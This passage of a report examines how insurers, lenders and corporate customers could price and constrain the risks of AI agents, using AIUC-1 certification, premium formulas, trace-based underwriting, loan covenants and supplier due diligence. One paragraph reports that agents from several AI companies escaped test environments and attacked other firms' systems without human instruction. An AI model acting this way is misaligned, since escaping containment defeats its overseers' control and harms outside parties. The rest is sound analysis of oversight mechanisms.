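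Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with three alternatives: ISO 42001, which certifies a company's system for managing AI; the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST; and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI. They found that only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on test scores. Some of them disclose that they work for AIUC, but the published texts are consistent with this finding. ISO 42001 never mentions hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), whereas AIUC-1 calls for specific safeguards and regular outside tests. However, the controls that AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board include no numerical pass marks, so a customer or insurer would need to see a certified agent's scores to know how good it is.

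Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to offer standards, audits and insurance together, with lower premiums for safer systems. ElevenLabs is AIUC's best-known customer. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that ElevenLabs claims to be the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, and that the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' own customers deploy.

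If the flats firm rented a certified agent, it would get some benefit from the supplier's certificate, but the certificate couldn't show whether the firm had set sensible payment limits. AIUC likewise advises the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured and controlled an agent properly.

The larger worry is that AIUC has too many roles. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out that it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification also picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. Weil makes the same comparison when he criticises paid verifiers. AIUC's founders answer that losses on certified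 agents would directly cost AIUC money.

That answer depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. ElevenLabs says unnamed "leading insurers" offer its cover, and if they pay most of a claim, AIUC has less to lose from certifying an agent too generously. The arrangement would be easier to trust if those insurers saw the full test results and sometimes repeated the tests. Zeltser advises buyers to treat the audit report as useful evidence, check exactly which agent and tools it covered, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

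### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers normally estimate future claims from past ones. There are few past claims for agents, and by the time there are many, the agents that caused them will be obsolete. Trout and colleagues therefore propose using test results as a substitute, in this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

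Severity is the cost of a typical failure. An insurer can often estimate it from human mistakes, since a leaked bank statement does similar damage whether a clerk or an agent leaked it. Probability is the chance of failure per task, estimated from performance evaluations. Exposure is the amount of work the agent does. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design and safeguards, the client's industry, and the chance of many clients claiming at once.

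Suppose the flats agent makes two costly wrong payments in 5,000 simulated repair requests, a rate of 0.04%. The firm handles 60,000 requests a year, so the insurer expects 24 such mistakes, and at $1,500 each they would cost $36,000. It takes off 20% because a manager approves the largest payments, then adds 10% for the sector and 20% for accumulation risk, which brings the total to about $38,000. With a 10% profit margin the premium is about $42,000. (This leaves out administrative costs.)

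Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, though. The 95% confidence interval for expected losses runs from about $4,000 to $130,000 a year. If the tester ran 50,000 requests and found 20 failures, the interval would narrow to roughly $22,000 to $56,000. Even then, the test would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in a million tasks. Red teaming can show how bad such a disaster might be, but not how likely it is. The estimate also assumes that the simulated requests resemble real ones.

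Insurers already adjust their prices for a client's safeguards. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for cyber clients with excellent security, and price differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance, based on engineers' safety reports. They also want a scoring schedule for agents, modelled on the one American property insurers use for fire protection, which gives each community up to 105.5 points for things like its water supply and fire crew training. Measuring exposure by actual use is newer. Insurers usually measure it by a client's size or revenue, which would treat a firm with one seldom-used agent like a firm of similar size that runs hundreds. The proposed remedy is to get usage figures from the companies that supply the models, much as some motor insurers collect data from cars.

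Trout and colleagues also looked for signs that AI is becoming safer overall. They built an index of incidents from public reports, lawsuits and the moderation figures of OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index of usage from user numbers, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose nearly fourfold and usage about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and it still fell in 44 of them.

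An underwriter can't do much with this ratio of incidents to usage, as the paper largely acknowledges. It rests on three yearly figures, it mixes real harm with blocked attempts, and consumer chatbots dominate the usage data. Firms also have good reason not to disclose their agents' failures. The index counts incidents without measuring their cost, so the average claim could be growing while the ratio falls.

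### Pricing from the agent's own logs

The tests described so far are simulations, but a deployer that already runs an agent has a record of the agent's actions. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting prices from these records, a method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the sequence of actions an agent takes during a task. The method prices each "episode", meaning one task that an agent carries out for a particular customer. The customer matters because the same command to overwrite a file may be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a bank.

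The software sorts the actions in a trace into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It scores each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The score for how hard an action is to undo multiplies all the others, so an action that only reads data counts as riskless. The software combines the average score with the scores of the worst actions and converts the result into a probability of a claim.

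The last step is to calculate the expected claim in dollars by multiplying the probability of a claim, the attribution score, the share of the loss that the insurer bears, and the average loss above the deductible and up to the policy limit. Suppose an episode has a 1% chance of causing a $60,000 loss, the attribution score is 0.8, the deductible is $10,000 and the client bears 10% of the rest. The expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $360.

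Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims data, so they simulated 25,000 episodes for four kinds of customer: read-only analysts, software companies, customer-support teams and financial operations. They also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents, based loss sizes on 31 public cases, and compared their loss categories with 10,037 recorded security incidents. Expert reviewers checked 300 of the method's labels and accepted 295 unchanged.

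In the simulation, an insurer that charged everyone the same price for the same product mispriced coverage by an average of $17,700 per episode. Pricing by trace cut the error to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers who used agents for documents and web tasks overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while those who used them for financial operations underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, an example of adverse selection.

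The direction of this result is believable, but the amounts are not a guide to real premiums, since nobody would pay an extra $17,000 to insure one routine document task. The comparison also favours trace pricing, because rules based on the same traces generated the losses that the prices had to match. In a separate check on real coding runs, the risk score identified the more dangerous of two runs only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

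Xu and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They present the results as evidence about which policies work better, and warn against treating them as final rates. Their real traces are mostly from coding, while demand for insurance may be strongest in finance, healthcare and customer support. The method also works only for agents with a defined job, fixed permissions and a history of similar tasks. The flats agent would qualify, but a general assistant that takes on any task its owner gives it would not.

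Perhaps the most useful finding is that accurate pricing did not reduce the worst losses. Those fell only when the software used the same score to intervene before a risky action, for example by calling in a human reviewer. On the real coding traces, with simulated losses, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 72% and sent 18.8% of episodes for review. A panel of AI reviewers needed to review 51.3% of episodes to get the same protection.

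### What the policy covers

The flats firm could buy a separate AI policy or an add-on to its cyber policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL among the companies offering specific cover for risks such as hallucinations, copyright infringement and models that perform worse than expected. Cover for poor performance works like a warranty. If a supplier promises that its model will read 95% of invoices correctly and it reads only 90%, the insurer pays an agreed sum. This cover is comparatively easy to price because both sides can measure the result, but it wouldn't compensate a tenant whose bank details the agent had leaked.

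Two newer entrants are closer to what the firm needs. One is Cowbell, which in November announced a separate liability policy for smaller American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). The policy is meant to cover losses that ordinary cyber and general liability policies leave out (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026).

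Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, launched in October with $10 million in funding. It plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Its funding is well below the limits of the largest specialist policies, so it would need backing from bigger insurers to compete for large clients. Like AIUC, Harbor would judge the safeguards of the clients it insures, though it would monitor those clients every day.

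The firm should also read the smaller clauses. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, because such a fault could hit thousands of clients at once. That would leave the flats firm, which rents its model, uninsured for a failure it can't prevent. Another clause sets out when several losses count as one claim. Suppose the agent pays a fake plumber $1,500 on 40 occasions and the policy has a $10,000 deductible for each claim. The insurer pays $50,000 if the payments count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 40.

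### How cyber insurers changed their wording

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Claims Journal reported that by late August several cyber insurers, including MSIG, QBE and Beazley, were reviewing their policies. They were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, and few were adding exclusions. QBE held that a cyber policy still covers the loss if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, such as a data breach.

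The difficult cases have no conventional attacker. Armilla's chief executive pointed out that an agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner deliberately gave it. If the flats agent misreads an invoice and pays $20,000 instead of $2,000, nobody has broken in, and some insurers may decide that this is not a cyber event. Executives were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents that work as designed, and for failures of one model that affect many organisations. The first exclusion would matter more to a firm like this one than any clarification about hacking.

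### Monitoring during the year

Many cyber insurers already scan their clients' systems throughout the year and warn them about weaknesses. For agents, AIUC's quarterly tests are the nearest equivalent in use, and Harbor proposes continuous monitoring. Trout and colleagues would have auditors report faults and give the client time to fix them, with the insurer's help. Clients that didn't fix them would pay more or lose their cover.

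In the longer run, they want cloud companies and model suppliers to send data directly to insurers. An insurer could then see which version of a model the flats firm uses, whether it has switched off any filters, how often its agent makes payments, and whether the manager's approval step is actually triggered. Insurers have similar arrangements with cloud companies for cyber risk, but for agents this is only a proposal. Some clients will dislike it because the data would also reveal a lot about their business.

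A cheaper alternative is to require the client to report important changes. AIUC-1 requires companies to name someone who approves changes such as a new model or the removal of a safeguard, and it gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of a change that matters. But that person works for the client, so an insurer that wants to know when an agent gets new permissions during the policy term still has to write a reporting duty into the policy.

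### When the firm makes a claim

If an agent starts paying false invoices, the firm has to stop it before dealing with questions of coverage. Cyber insurers already provide a 24-hour hotline and a panel of lawyers and forensic specialists. Trout and colleagues say the technical response to an agent emergency is much less developed. Someone has to work out what is going wrong, cut the agent off from the bank account and return it to a safe state, and few of the usual specialists know how to do this.

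The claims adjuster then reconstructs what happened, mostly from the logs. Without good logs, the adjuster has little evidence beyond the firm's own account. If the policy excludes faults in the underlying model, the adjuster may need to give that model the same instructions without the firm's software and see whether the mistake recurs. This test is not always conclusive, because models can respond differently each time and the supplier may have withdrawn the version involved.

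An insurer can also use the logs against the firm. If the firm's application said that a manager approves every payment above $1,000, but the logs show that this step was never switched on, the insurer could seek rescission, which means cancelling the policy from its start because the application was materially wrong. If the step was in place when the firm applied and an engineer removed it later, the application was accurate, and the insurer would need a clause that required the firm to keep the step in place.

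## The case for lenders: covenants in project finance and in loans to AI users

Lenders have more experience than insurers with promises about what a firm will do after it signs. Their loans often run for many years, and they use covenants to control what the borrower does until the loan is repaid. The most detailed covenants are in project finance, where banks closely follow the building and running of a power station or pipeline. Project finance is probably where lenders are most able to regulate a dangerous business, if they can do so at all.

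### How project finance works

In project finance, lenders expect repayment from the income of a single project. Suppose an energy group plans a $1 billion power station. It sets up a new company solely for that project, gives it $300 million and has it borrow the other $700 million. If the power station never works, the banks can seize what the new company owns, but they generally can't pursue the group's other businesses. Bankers call such a loan non-recourse.

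A bank that can't collect the debt from a project company's parent has good reason to study the project itself. It reads the construction and sales contracts before lending, and it takes security over nearly all the company's assets, including its bank accounts. Because the company has only one business, its managers can't easily move money to activities the bank doesn't monitor.

A recent example is the fourth "train", or production line, at Rio Grande LNG, a Texas plant that will cool natural gas into a liquid for export. The developer, NextDecade, announced on Business Wire a seven-year, non-recourse bank loan of $3.85 billion. NextDecade also committed about $1.13 billion, which its subsidiaries borrowed elsewhere. NextDecade's *Credit Agreement* (2025) lists 29 banks and other institutions as arrangers of the loan, and the borrower is a company set up for this train. The companion contract,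 Rio Grande LNG Train 4's *Common Terms Agreement* (2025), adds representatives of the various senior lenders and an agent to coordinate them. Cheniere, another gas exporter, has a similar structure at Corpus Christi. In 2022 it described its borrowing companies there as legally separate from the parent, with their own capital structures.

Banks usually pay out a construction loan in instalments over several years, so they can hold back next month's payment if this month's work is bad.

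### The lenders' tools, from signing to default

The first tool is the condition precedent, something the borrower must show or do before the bank lends. The Rio Grande agreement has separate lists of conditions for the closing and first loan, for later construction loans, and for turning the construction debt into a long-term loan. Lenders typically ask for signed contracts, permits and proof of insurance at the start. Before each later loan, they usually want confirmation that the borrower is not in default and still has enough money to finish the project.

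Representations are the borrower's statements of fact. At Rio Grande they include statements about lawsuits, government approvals, environmental matters and insurance. A materially false one can put the borrower in default even if nobody has lost money yet. This resembles an insurer's right to cancel a policy over an inaccurate application, except that a project borrower usually has to repeat its main representations each time it draws money. A statement that was true in January can therefore put the borrower in default if it is repeated in March and is by then materially false.

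Covenants govern what the borrower does between payments. NextDecade's borrower promises to comply with its permits and main contracts and to let the lenders inspect the project. Other covenants limit its ability to sell assets, take on debt, change important contracts or make capital improvements. The borrower must also send the lenders reports on construction, insurance, gas supply and environmental and social matters.

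Bankers can't judge whether a weld is sound, so they appoint an independent engineer. The borrower normally pays the engineer's fees, but the engineer advises the lenders. This is close to the arrangement Weil wants for AI, in which a technical expert answers to a party that loses money if the expert is wrong. The Rio Grande agreement includes standard certificates for the engineer to sign when the borrower draws money and when the construction loan converts to a long-term loan. It also sets a reliability test, which lenders typically use to check that a finished plant can keep producing at the promised rate.

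The borrower's own officers sign compliance certificates, which are a form of attestation (a formal statement that a control or condition exists). These certificates are weaker evidence than the engineer's because they come from the company whose conduct is in question, but a named person has to check before signing. Some include calculations that the bank can verify, such as the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due.

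Owners can often take money out only if that ratio is high enough. If a plant has $500 million available and owes $400 million for the year, its ratio is 1.25. If the amount available falls to $440 million, the ratio is 1.1. The plant could still pay its lenders in full, but with a threshold of 1.2, its owners would receive no dividend until the ratio recovered. The Rio Grande agreement restricts distributions to owners and requires certificates of this ratio. Blocking a dividend hurts the people who control the company without endangering the project, so lenders can use it for problems that don't justify a default.

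When a borrower breaks a covenant, it usually gets a cure period in which to fix the problem. Thirty days is common, and lenders may allow longer if the borrower is making progress. The period is much shorter for missed payments. If the borrower doesn't fix the breach in time, the lenders can declare a default, stop advancing money and demand immediate repayment of the whole loan.

Lenders can also step in, which means taking over the borrower's role in the project or appointing someone else to do so. This only works if the builder, suppliers and customers agree beforehand, so lenders ask them to sign consent agreements. These companies typically promise to warn the lenders before ending a contract and to give them time to fix the problem. The Rio Grande agreement has a schedule of these consent agreements attached to its closing conditions. Few banks want to run a gas plant, so they mainly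 use the right to keep contracts in force while they find a competent replacement.

Suppose an engineer inspecting a pipeline finds that a contractor has skipped some weld tests. The engineer refuses to sign the next certificate, and the bank holds back that month's payment. The contractor then tests the welds to get paid, without anyone having to declare a default or go to court.

An AI equivalent would need someone who could judge an agent as well as the engineer judges a weld, and a standard to judge it against. At Rio Grande, much of what the lenders enforce comes from public authorities. Breaches involving important government approvals can lead to default, as can a "FERC Remand Condition", which apparently refers to a court's decision to send the plant's approval back to the federal energy regulator. A firm that lets an agent pay invoices has no comparable permit for its bank to enforce.

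### The Equator Principles

Banks have tried to fill a similar gap in environmental rules with the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for financing large projects. Ten banks launched it in 2003, and well over a hundred institutions have adopted it since. The fourth version, in force since 2020, covers project finance for projects costing at least $10 million. It also covers corporate loans of at least $50 million that run for at least two years, if most of the money goes to one project that the borrower controls.

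The bank first puts the project in a risk category. Category A projects may cause significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented, such as flooding a valley for a dam. Category B covers more limited harm that is mostly local and reversible, and Category C covers little or none. For A projects and many B projects, the borrower assesses the risks and consults the people affected. An independent consultant reviews the documents for all A projects and some B projects.

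If the project falls short of the applicable standards, the borrower writes an action plan to close the gaps. The loan agreement makes the plan a covenant, and the borrower reports on its compliance at least once a year. Category A projects also need an independent consultant, or other outside experts, to check the borrower's monitoring after the loan closes. If the borrower fails to comply, the bank is supposed to work with it on a remedy first, but can eventually call a default.

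NextDecade's agreement has sections on environmental and social reporting and on disclosure under the Equator Principles. It also lists a "Project Environmental Default" among the events that can let lenders demand repayment.

The same kind of sorting could work for AI agents. A bank might ignore an agent that only reads documents, accept a short report on one whose actions staff can reverse, and require independent testing of one that can send money abroad.

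### Did the Principles change what banks finance?

The Principles have clearly produced procedures and reports, but the evidence that they reduced harm is much weaker. *Banking on the Equator* (2007), by the economists Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam, compared adopting banks with non-adopters. Adopters tended to be larger and had stronger social and environmental policies. An event study, which looks for unusual share-price movements around an announcement, found little shareholder reaction. Scholtens and Dam interpreted adoption mainly as a way to signal responsible conduct. Their comparison can't show whether the Principles improved the banks or banks with better policies were more likely to adopt them.

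Critics argue that adopters changed their reporting more than their lending. In *Unproven Principles* (2005), BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors banks, complained that the banks disclosed too little for outsiders to judge the effect. Adopters now disclose more, including yearly counts of closed deals by risk category, sector and region. But they don't have to reveal how many projects they turned down, or how many people lost their land to the ones they financed. The published figures therefore can't show whether the critics are right. Even a count of refusals would leave out projects that banks improved before lending.

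The Dakota Access oil pipeline is a difficult case for supporters of regulation by lenders. Most of the banks behind its $2.5 billion loan had adopted the Equator Principles. The Standing Rock Sioux objected to the pipeline crossing beneath a lake that supplies the tribe's water, and protests drew attention to the lenders. ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan in 2017, but selling a loan removes a worried lender without changing the project, and the pipeline opened that year. The version of the Principles then in force largely accepted compliance with American law as sufficient. The 2020 revision tightened the rules on Indigenous peoples, but the banks had learned from the episode only after paying out most of the money.

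Membership is also voluntary. Four large American banks, including JPMorgan and Citi, left the list of adopters in 2024, though some said they would keep using the Principles as guidance. JPMorgan and Citi both helped arrange the Rio Grande loan.

### When supervision makes the lender liable

A lender that supervises a borrower closely may take on some of the borrower's legal responsibility. The classic American case is *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990). Fleet Factors lent money to a cloth printer in Georgia, with its customers' unpaid bills as security and the plant as additional security. After the printer went bankrupt, federal environmental officials found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos at the plant, spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them, and sued Fleet for the cost.

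Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, exempted a lender that held property as security "without participating in the management" of it. The appeals court interpreted the exemption narrowly, ruling that a lender that never ran the plant could still be liable if it took part in the firm's financial management to a degree that indicated a "capacity to influence" how the firm treated waste.

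The judges expected their ruling to make lenders investigate how borrowers handled waste and insist on better practices. But a cautious lender could decide to do neither, since a covenant that let it supervise waste might be used in court as evidence of its influence.

Since Congress changed the law in 1996, a lender counts as participating in management only if it actually does so, and an unused ability to influence the borrower is not enough. The lender can put environmental covenants in the loan, inspect the site, demand a clean-up and enforce the agreement without becoming liable for those acts alone. But it can lose its protection if it takes over environmental compliance decisions or the day-to-day running of the business while the borrower still controls the site.

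Making lenders liable can reduce safety, even when they respond rationally. The economist Rohan Pitchford showed why in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995). Suppose the owner of a small chemical firm keeps $4 million if there is no accident and loses the firm if there is one. An accident has a 5% chance of happening and would cause $10 million of harm. If the bank becomes liable for that harm, its expected costs rise by $500,000. A ruined firm can't pay more, so the bank has to recover those costs when there is no accident. The owner then keeps only about $3.5 million after a safe year, and has less to gain from preventing an accident.

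This perverse effect depends on the bank not being able to see how careful the owner is. If the bank can check a safeguard and make it a condition of the loan, greater liability gives it a reason to insist on that safeguard. Lender liability is therefore more promising for safeguards such as a tested cap on an agent's payments than for general good management.

The 1996 protection covers hazardous waste, and a bank has no equivalent safe harbour for harm done by a borrower's AI agents. The bank's risk of liability is probably small if it only receives test results and enforces the loan. The risk would be higher if bank staff chose the agent's permissions or approved its individual decisions. A sensible lender would ask for proof that the borrower has a working limit on its agents and let the borrower decide how to build it.

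### What law firms advise

The law firm Goulston & Storrs gives advice on AI in loan agreements in *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026). It suggests that lenders ask borrowers that depend heavily on AI how they earn revenue from it, how they train and maintain their models, and how far they rely on other companies' data or tools. The firm thinks standard checklists may not cover these points.

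The firm would also refine the borrower's representations, which might state that the borrower has the right to train on its customers' data, obtained its data legally and knows of no misuse of its models. Lenders could then ask the borrower to report regulatory inquiries, significant data incidents, AI lawsuits and "material model failures".

The suggestion closest to this report's subject is a covenant to maintain reasonable AI governance, internal controls and risk policies. Goulston & Storrs values it partly as an early warning, because weak oversight may later disrupt the business. But "reasonable" is vague enough that a firm with detailed written policies and an unsupervised payment agent could probably claim to comply, and its bank might not discover the problem until the money was gone.

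Other advisers focus more on the loan's financial terms and the borrower's intellectual property. *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025), an article from the law firm Sidley, recommends financial covenants that allow for AI companies' volatile revenue and hard-to-value assets. Bloomberg Law's *How AI Training Data Disputes May Shape Lending Risks* (2025) proposes covenants on intellectual property because lawsuits over training data could weaken a borrower's credit. Katten, another law firm, devotes most of its June 2026 guidance to lenders' own use of AI, but it also advises lenders to consider whether their usual checks cover the operational risks of AI in borrowers' businesses.

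### What lenders have put in agreements

Practice is harder to observe because most loan agreements are private. LexisNexis' *New AI Provisions in Credit Agreements Tracker!* (2025) announced a database of AI terms in publicly filed agreements. It reported that borrowers and lenders had started to include such terms, some about how AI might affect the borrower's business and others that were general AI covenants. This doesn't show that lenders are asking for limits on agents, because even a statement that a rival's AI may reduce sales would count as an AI provision.

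LexisNexis set up the tracker partly to see whether standard wording would emerge. A year later, Goulston & Storrs still thought a uniform market standard was unlikely soon. Lenders can agree on terms faster when they need to. LSTA's *Loan Market Covenant Trends* (2026), from the American loan market's trade association, reports that agreements for loans backed by crypto assets are beginning to share core terms on valuing, holding and seizing the collateral. Every such lender needs those terms because they protect the asset that secures the loan. Lenders have less need for shared terms on an AI agent that answers tenants' emails, because such an agent is rarely collateral.

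Lenders think about AI, but mostly as a threat or benefit to the borrower's sales. The Federal Reserve's *The January 2026 Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2026) asked 60 domestic banks how AI affected their willingness to approve business loans compared with the start of 2025. For firms hurt by AI, the share of banks that had become less willing exceeded the share that had become more willing by at least 50 percentage points. For firms benefiting from AI, the share that had become more willing was larger by between 10 and 20 points. The survey summary does not mention safeguards. A firm that raised its profits by letting agents work unsupervised could have counted as a better borrower.

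Private lenders take a similar view. Shperlik (2026), in *Private debt managers filter AI risk in software lending*, found that they lend small amounts relative to a company's value and rely on proprietary data and direct measures of cash flow. The photo-printing company Shutterfly acknowledged in bond documents in June that AI-made images could affect demand for its products, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *Apollo’s Shutterfly Debt Concessions Highlight AI and Competitive Pressures* (2026).

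One striking AI clause protects the borrower. Eastmoney's 2026 report *AI冲击也能算“不可抗力”？* (roughly, "Can an AI shock count as force majeure?") describes a €470 million loan for the purchase of Terras, a German construction group. A borrower that misses an interest payment often has 30 days to catch up before lenders can act. Terras's new owner, the private equity firm H.I.G. Capital, obtained a clause that can pause this grace period while AI is disrupting the business. Someone familiar with the deal said Terras itself could judge whether the disruption was continuing. Lenders removed similar wording from a €4.7 billion loan for Bain Capital's purchase of the engine maker Everllence.

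Both sides were arguing over who should wait to be paid if AI damages the business. Lenders won one of the two disputes over contract terms, but these disputes had little to do with how either company controls its own agents.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a lender refusing credit because a borrower's AI agents lacked adequate controls, though there may have been some refusals of this kind, since banks seldom explain them in public. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that banks had recently become more reluctant to finance AI deals, but attributed this to falling share prices and doubts about the industry's growth.

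### Covenants a bank could use for AI agents

Suppose the firm that manages 4,000 rented flats wants to borrow $8 million to buy a competitor. The bank could ask for the following covenants, which are invented for illustration and simpler than a lawyer would draft.

| The firm's promise | How the bank could check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| List every agent that can move money, delete records or contact outsiders, and update the list each quarter | Compare it with access settings in the firm's software | Moderate, since staff may leave an agent off |
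| Obtain an independent test before an agent gains new authority, such as permission to delete tenancy records | Match the test report to the date on which access changed | Easy to confirm that a test took place, harder to judge its quality |
| Have a manager release every payment above $1,000 | Set the limit on the firm's bank account | Easy if the lender also holds the account |
| Stop each agent in the middle of a task twice a year, as a drill | Send an observer or read the logs | Easy |
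| Report any agent error costing more than $50,000 within five working days | Compare reports with insurance claims and accounts | Hard if the firm hides or misses the error |
| Keep insurance that covers losses caused by agents | Have an insurance adviser read the policy | Fairly easy |
| Supervise all agents adequately | Ask the firm | Very hard |

The payment limit is the most attractive of these, because the bank wouldn't have to trust the firm's description of its own software. If the agent tried to pay a fake plumber $20,000, the account wouldn't release the money unless a manager approved it. Project lenders use their control of the borrower's accounts in a similar way. The bank still couldn't tell whether the manager had read the invoice, and the limit wouldn't stop a fraudster from collecting many small payments.

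The insurance covenant could reveal gaps in cover that customers miss when they only ask whether a supplier is insured. NextDecade's agreement includes certificates from an insurance adviser, who can tell the lenders whether the cover is suitable. A bank lending to the flats firm could likewise pay an adviser to find an AI exclusion that its own staff would miss.

The independent test is the covenant most like a condition precedent, because the firm must pass it before giving the agent new authority. If every new tool or model counts as new authority, the firm will need a test every few weeks, but if only a change in job title counts, an engineer could raise the agent's payment limit tenfold without triggering one. A workable clause would probably list the actions and amounts that require a test, and require another when the firm replaces the underlying model.

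The penalty also has to fit the breach. The firm wouldn't believe a bank that threatened to call in its $8 million loan over a missed drill. The bank could instead block dividends until the firm held the drill, or raise the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, which would cost the firm $20,000 a year. Sustainability-linked loans already adjust the interest rate according to whether the borrower meets social or environmental targets.

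### Why an ordinary loan gives less control

A bank may have little reason to use these covenants on the flats firm. Suppose the firm has $1.5 million a year available for debt payments and owes $1.1 million, a ratio of about 1.36. The agent's routine payment mistakes, $36,000 a year in the earlier example, would reduce the ratio only to 1.33. A leak of tenants' bank details that cost $600,000 would cut it to 0.82, and the firm would need reserves or new money to keep paying. The bank can therefore mostly ignore the routine mistakes, but it should care about the risk of a leak.

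The loan also gives the bank fewer chances to act than project finance lenders have. The firm would probably receive all $8 million on the day it bought its competitor, so the bank would have no monthly construction payment to withhold and no independent engineer on site. The firm can move money between its several activities. It could also replace the loan if another bank offered easier terms, whereas replacing project finance lenders halfway through construction is difficult and expensive.

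Ordinary lenders usually rely on financial covenants, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* explains that these are meant to reveal financial trouble before a default, while the lender can still intervene. They give poor warning of the risks from AI agents, because an agent with too much access may cause no loss for two years and then a very large one, and the borrower's accounts would look healthy until then. Financial Planning's *Private credit drops safeguard to win deals on Wall Street terms* reports that even these covenants are disappearing from some loans.

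Lenders can be powerful when a borrower does breach a covenant. Breaches are rising, and in *Don't Panic* (2025), Billah and Gavant advise lenders to respond quickly. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), the finance professors Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts compared firms just above and just below the limits in their financial covenants. Firms that breached a limit then cut capital investment sharply. Because the two groups were otherwise similar, this is good evidence that creditors influenced managers by threatening to demand early repayment.

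Creditors may not make firms safer, because safety equipment costs money and a bank worried about repayment may want less spending of every kind. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injury rates rose when firms had more debt or their cash flow fell. An indebted company might similarly lay off the clerk who checks its AI agent's payments and not hire a replacement. A covenant that protects the clerk's job, or at least the check, would conflict with the bank's demand for lower costs.

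Some ordinary lenders do have better access to information. PYMNTS's *How Private Credit Is Turning Corporate Treasurers Into Data Vendors* (2026) reports that private lenders can negotiate for detailed operating data as they provide a larger share of corporate borrowing. A lender that already receives daily payment records could check them for unusual payments by agents at little extra cost, though payment records won't show whether an agent has been reading private files.

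A revolving credit line is the nearest ordinary equivalent to a construction loan. The borrower borrows and repays as needed, and usually must repeat its main representations before each new draw. If the flats firm needed $500,000 to pay contractors in the winter, the bank could require it to confirm that every agent with new authority had passed its test, but a firm that never drew on the line would not have to confirm this.

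## The case for customers: due diligence before a contract

A customer that pays a supplier every month has more chances to ask about the supplier's AI agents than a lender that has already paid out its loan. The customer also starts asking earlier, during due diligence before signing, when the supplier is most eager to please.

Suppose a bank is considering a company whose AI agent handles disputed card charges. The agent reads a cardholder's complaint, looks at the account, and either refunds the charge or rejects the complaint. The contract would pay the company $400,000 a year, so it has good reason to answer the bank's questions.

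### The questionnaire

Banks usually start with a questionnaire. Many large customers adapt a shared template, such as one from the Cloud Security Alliance or Shared Assessments, an industry group. The long versions contain hundreds of questions, mostly about ordinary security, such as who has administrator passwords and how quickly the supplier can restore a backup.

Good answers to those questions would tell the bank little about the agent. The bank would also need to know the largest refund the agent can make without a person's approval, which accounts it can open, whose model it runs on, and whether the supplier gives notice before changing that model. It should also ask how someone would stop the agent halfway through a batch of refunds.

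Customers rarely publish their forms, so it is hard to tell how many ask such things. The clearest public examples from 2026 are the questions supervisors ask banks. According to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), federal examiners ask about controls such as "kill switches", and about a bank's vendors and their subcontractors. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. A bank that has to answer these questions about a rented agent will presumably pass them on to the supplier.

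### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 show

For anything important, the bank will want more than the supplier's own answers. In software, that usually means a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote the criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing.

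In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Suppose the supplier requires a manager to approve each new employee's access to cardholders' accounts. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the procedure exists and would work if staff followed it. For a Type II report, the auditor might pick 25 people who joined during the period and check that a manager approved access for each one. If two approvals are missing, the report lists them as exceptions. Type II is therefore much better evidence, and a bank should question why a supplier has offered only Type I reports for three years.

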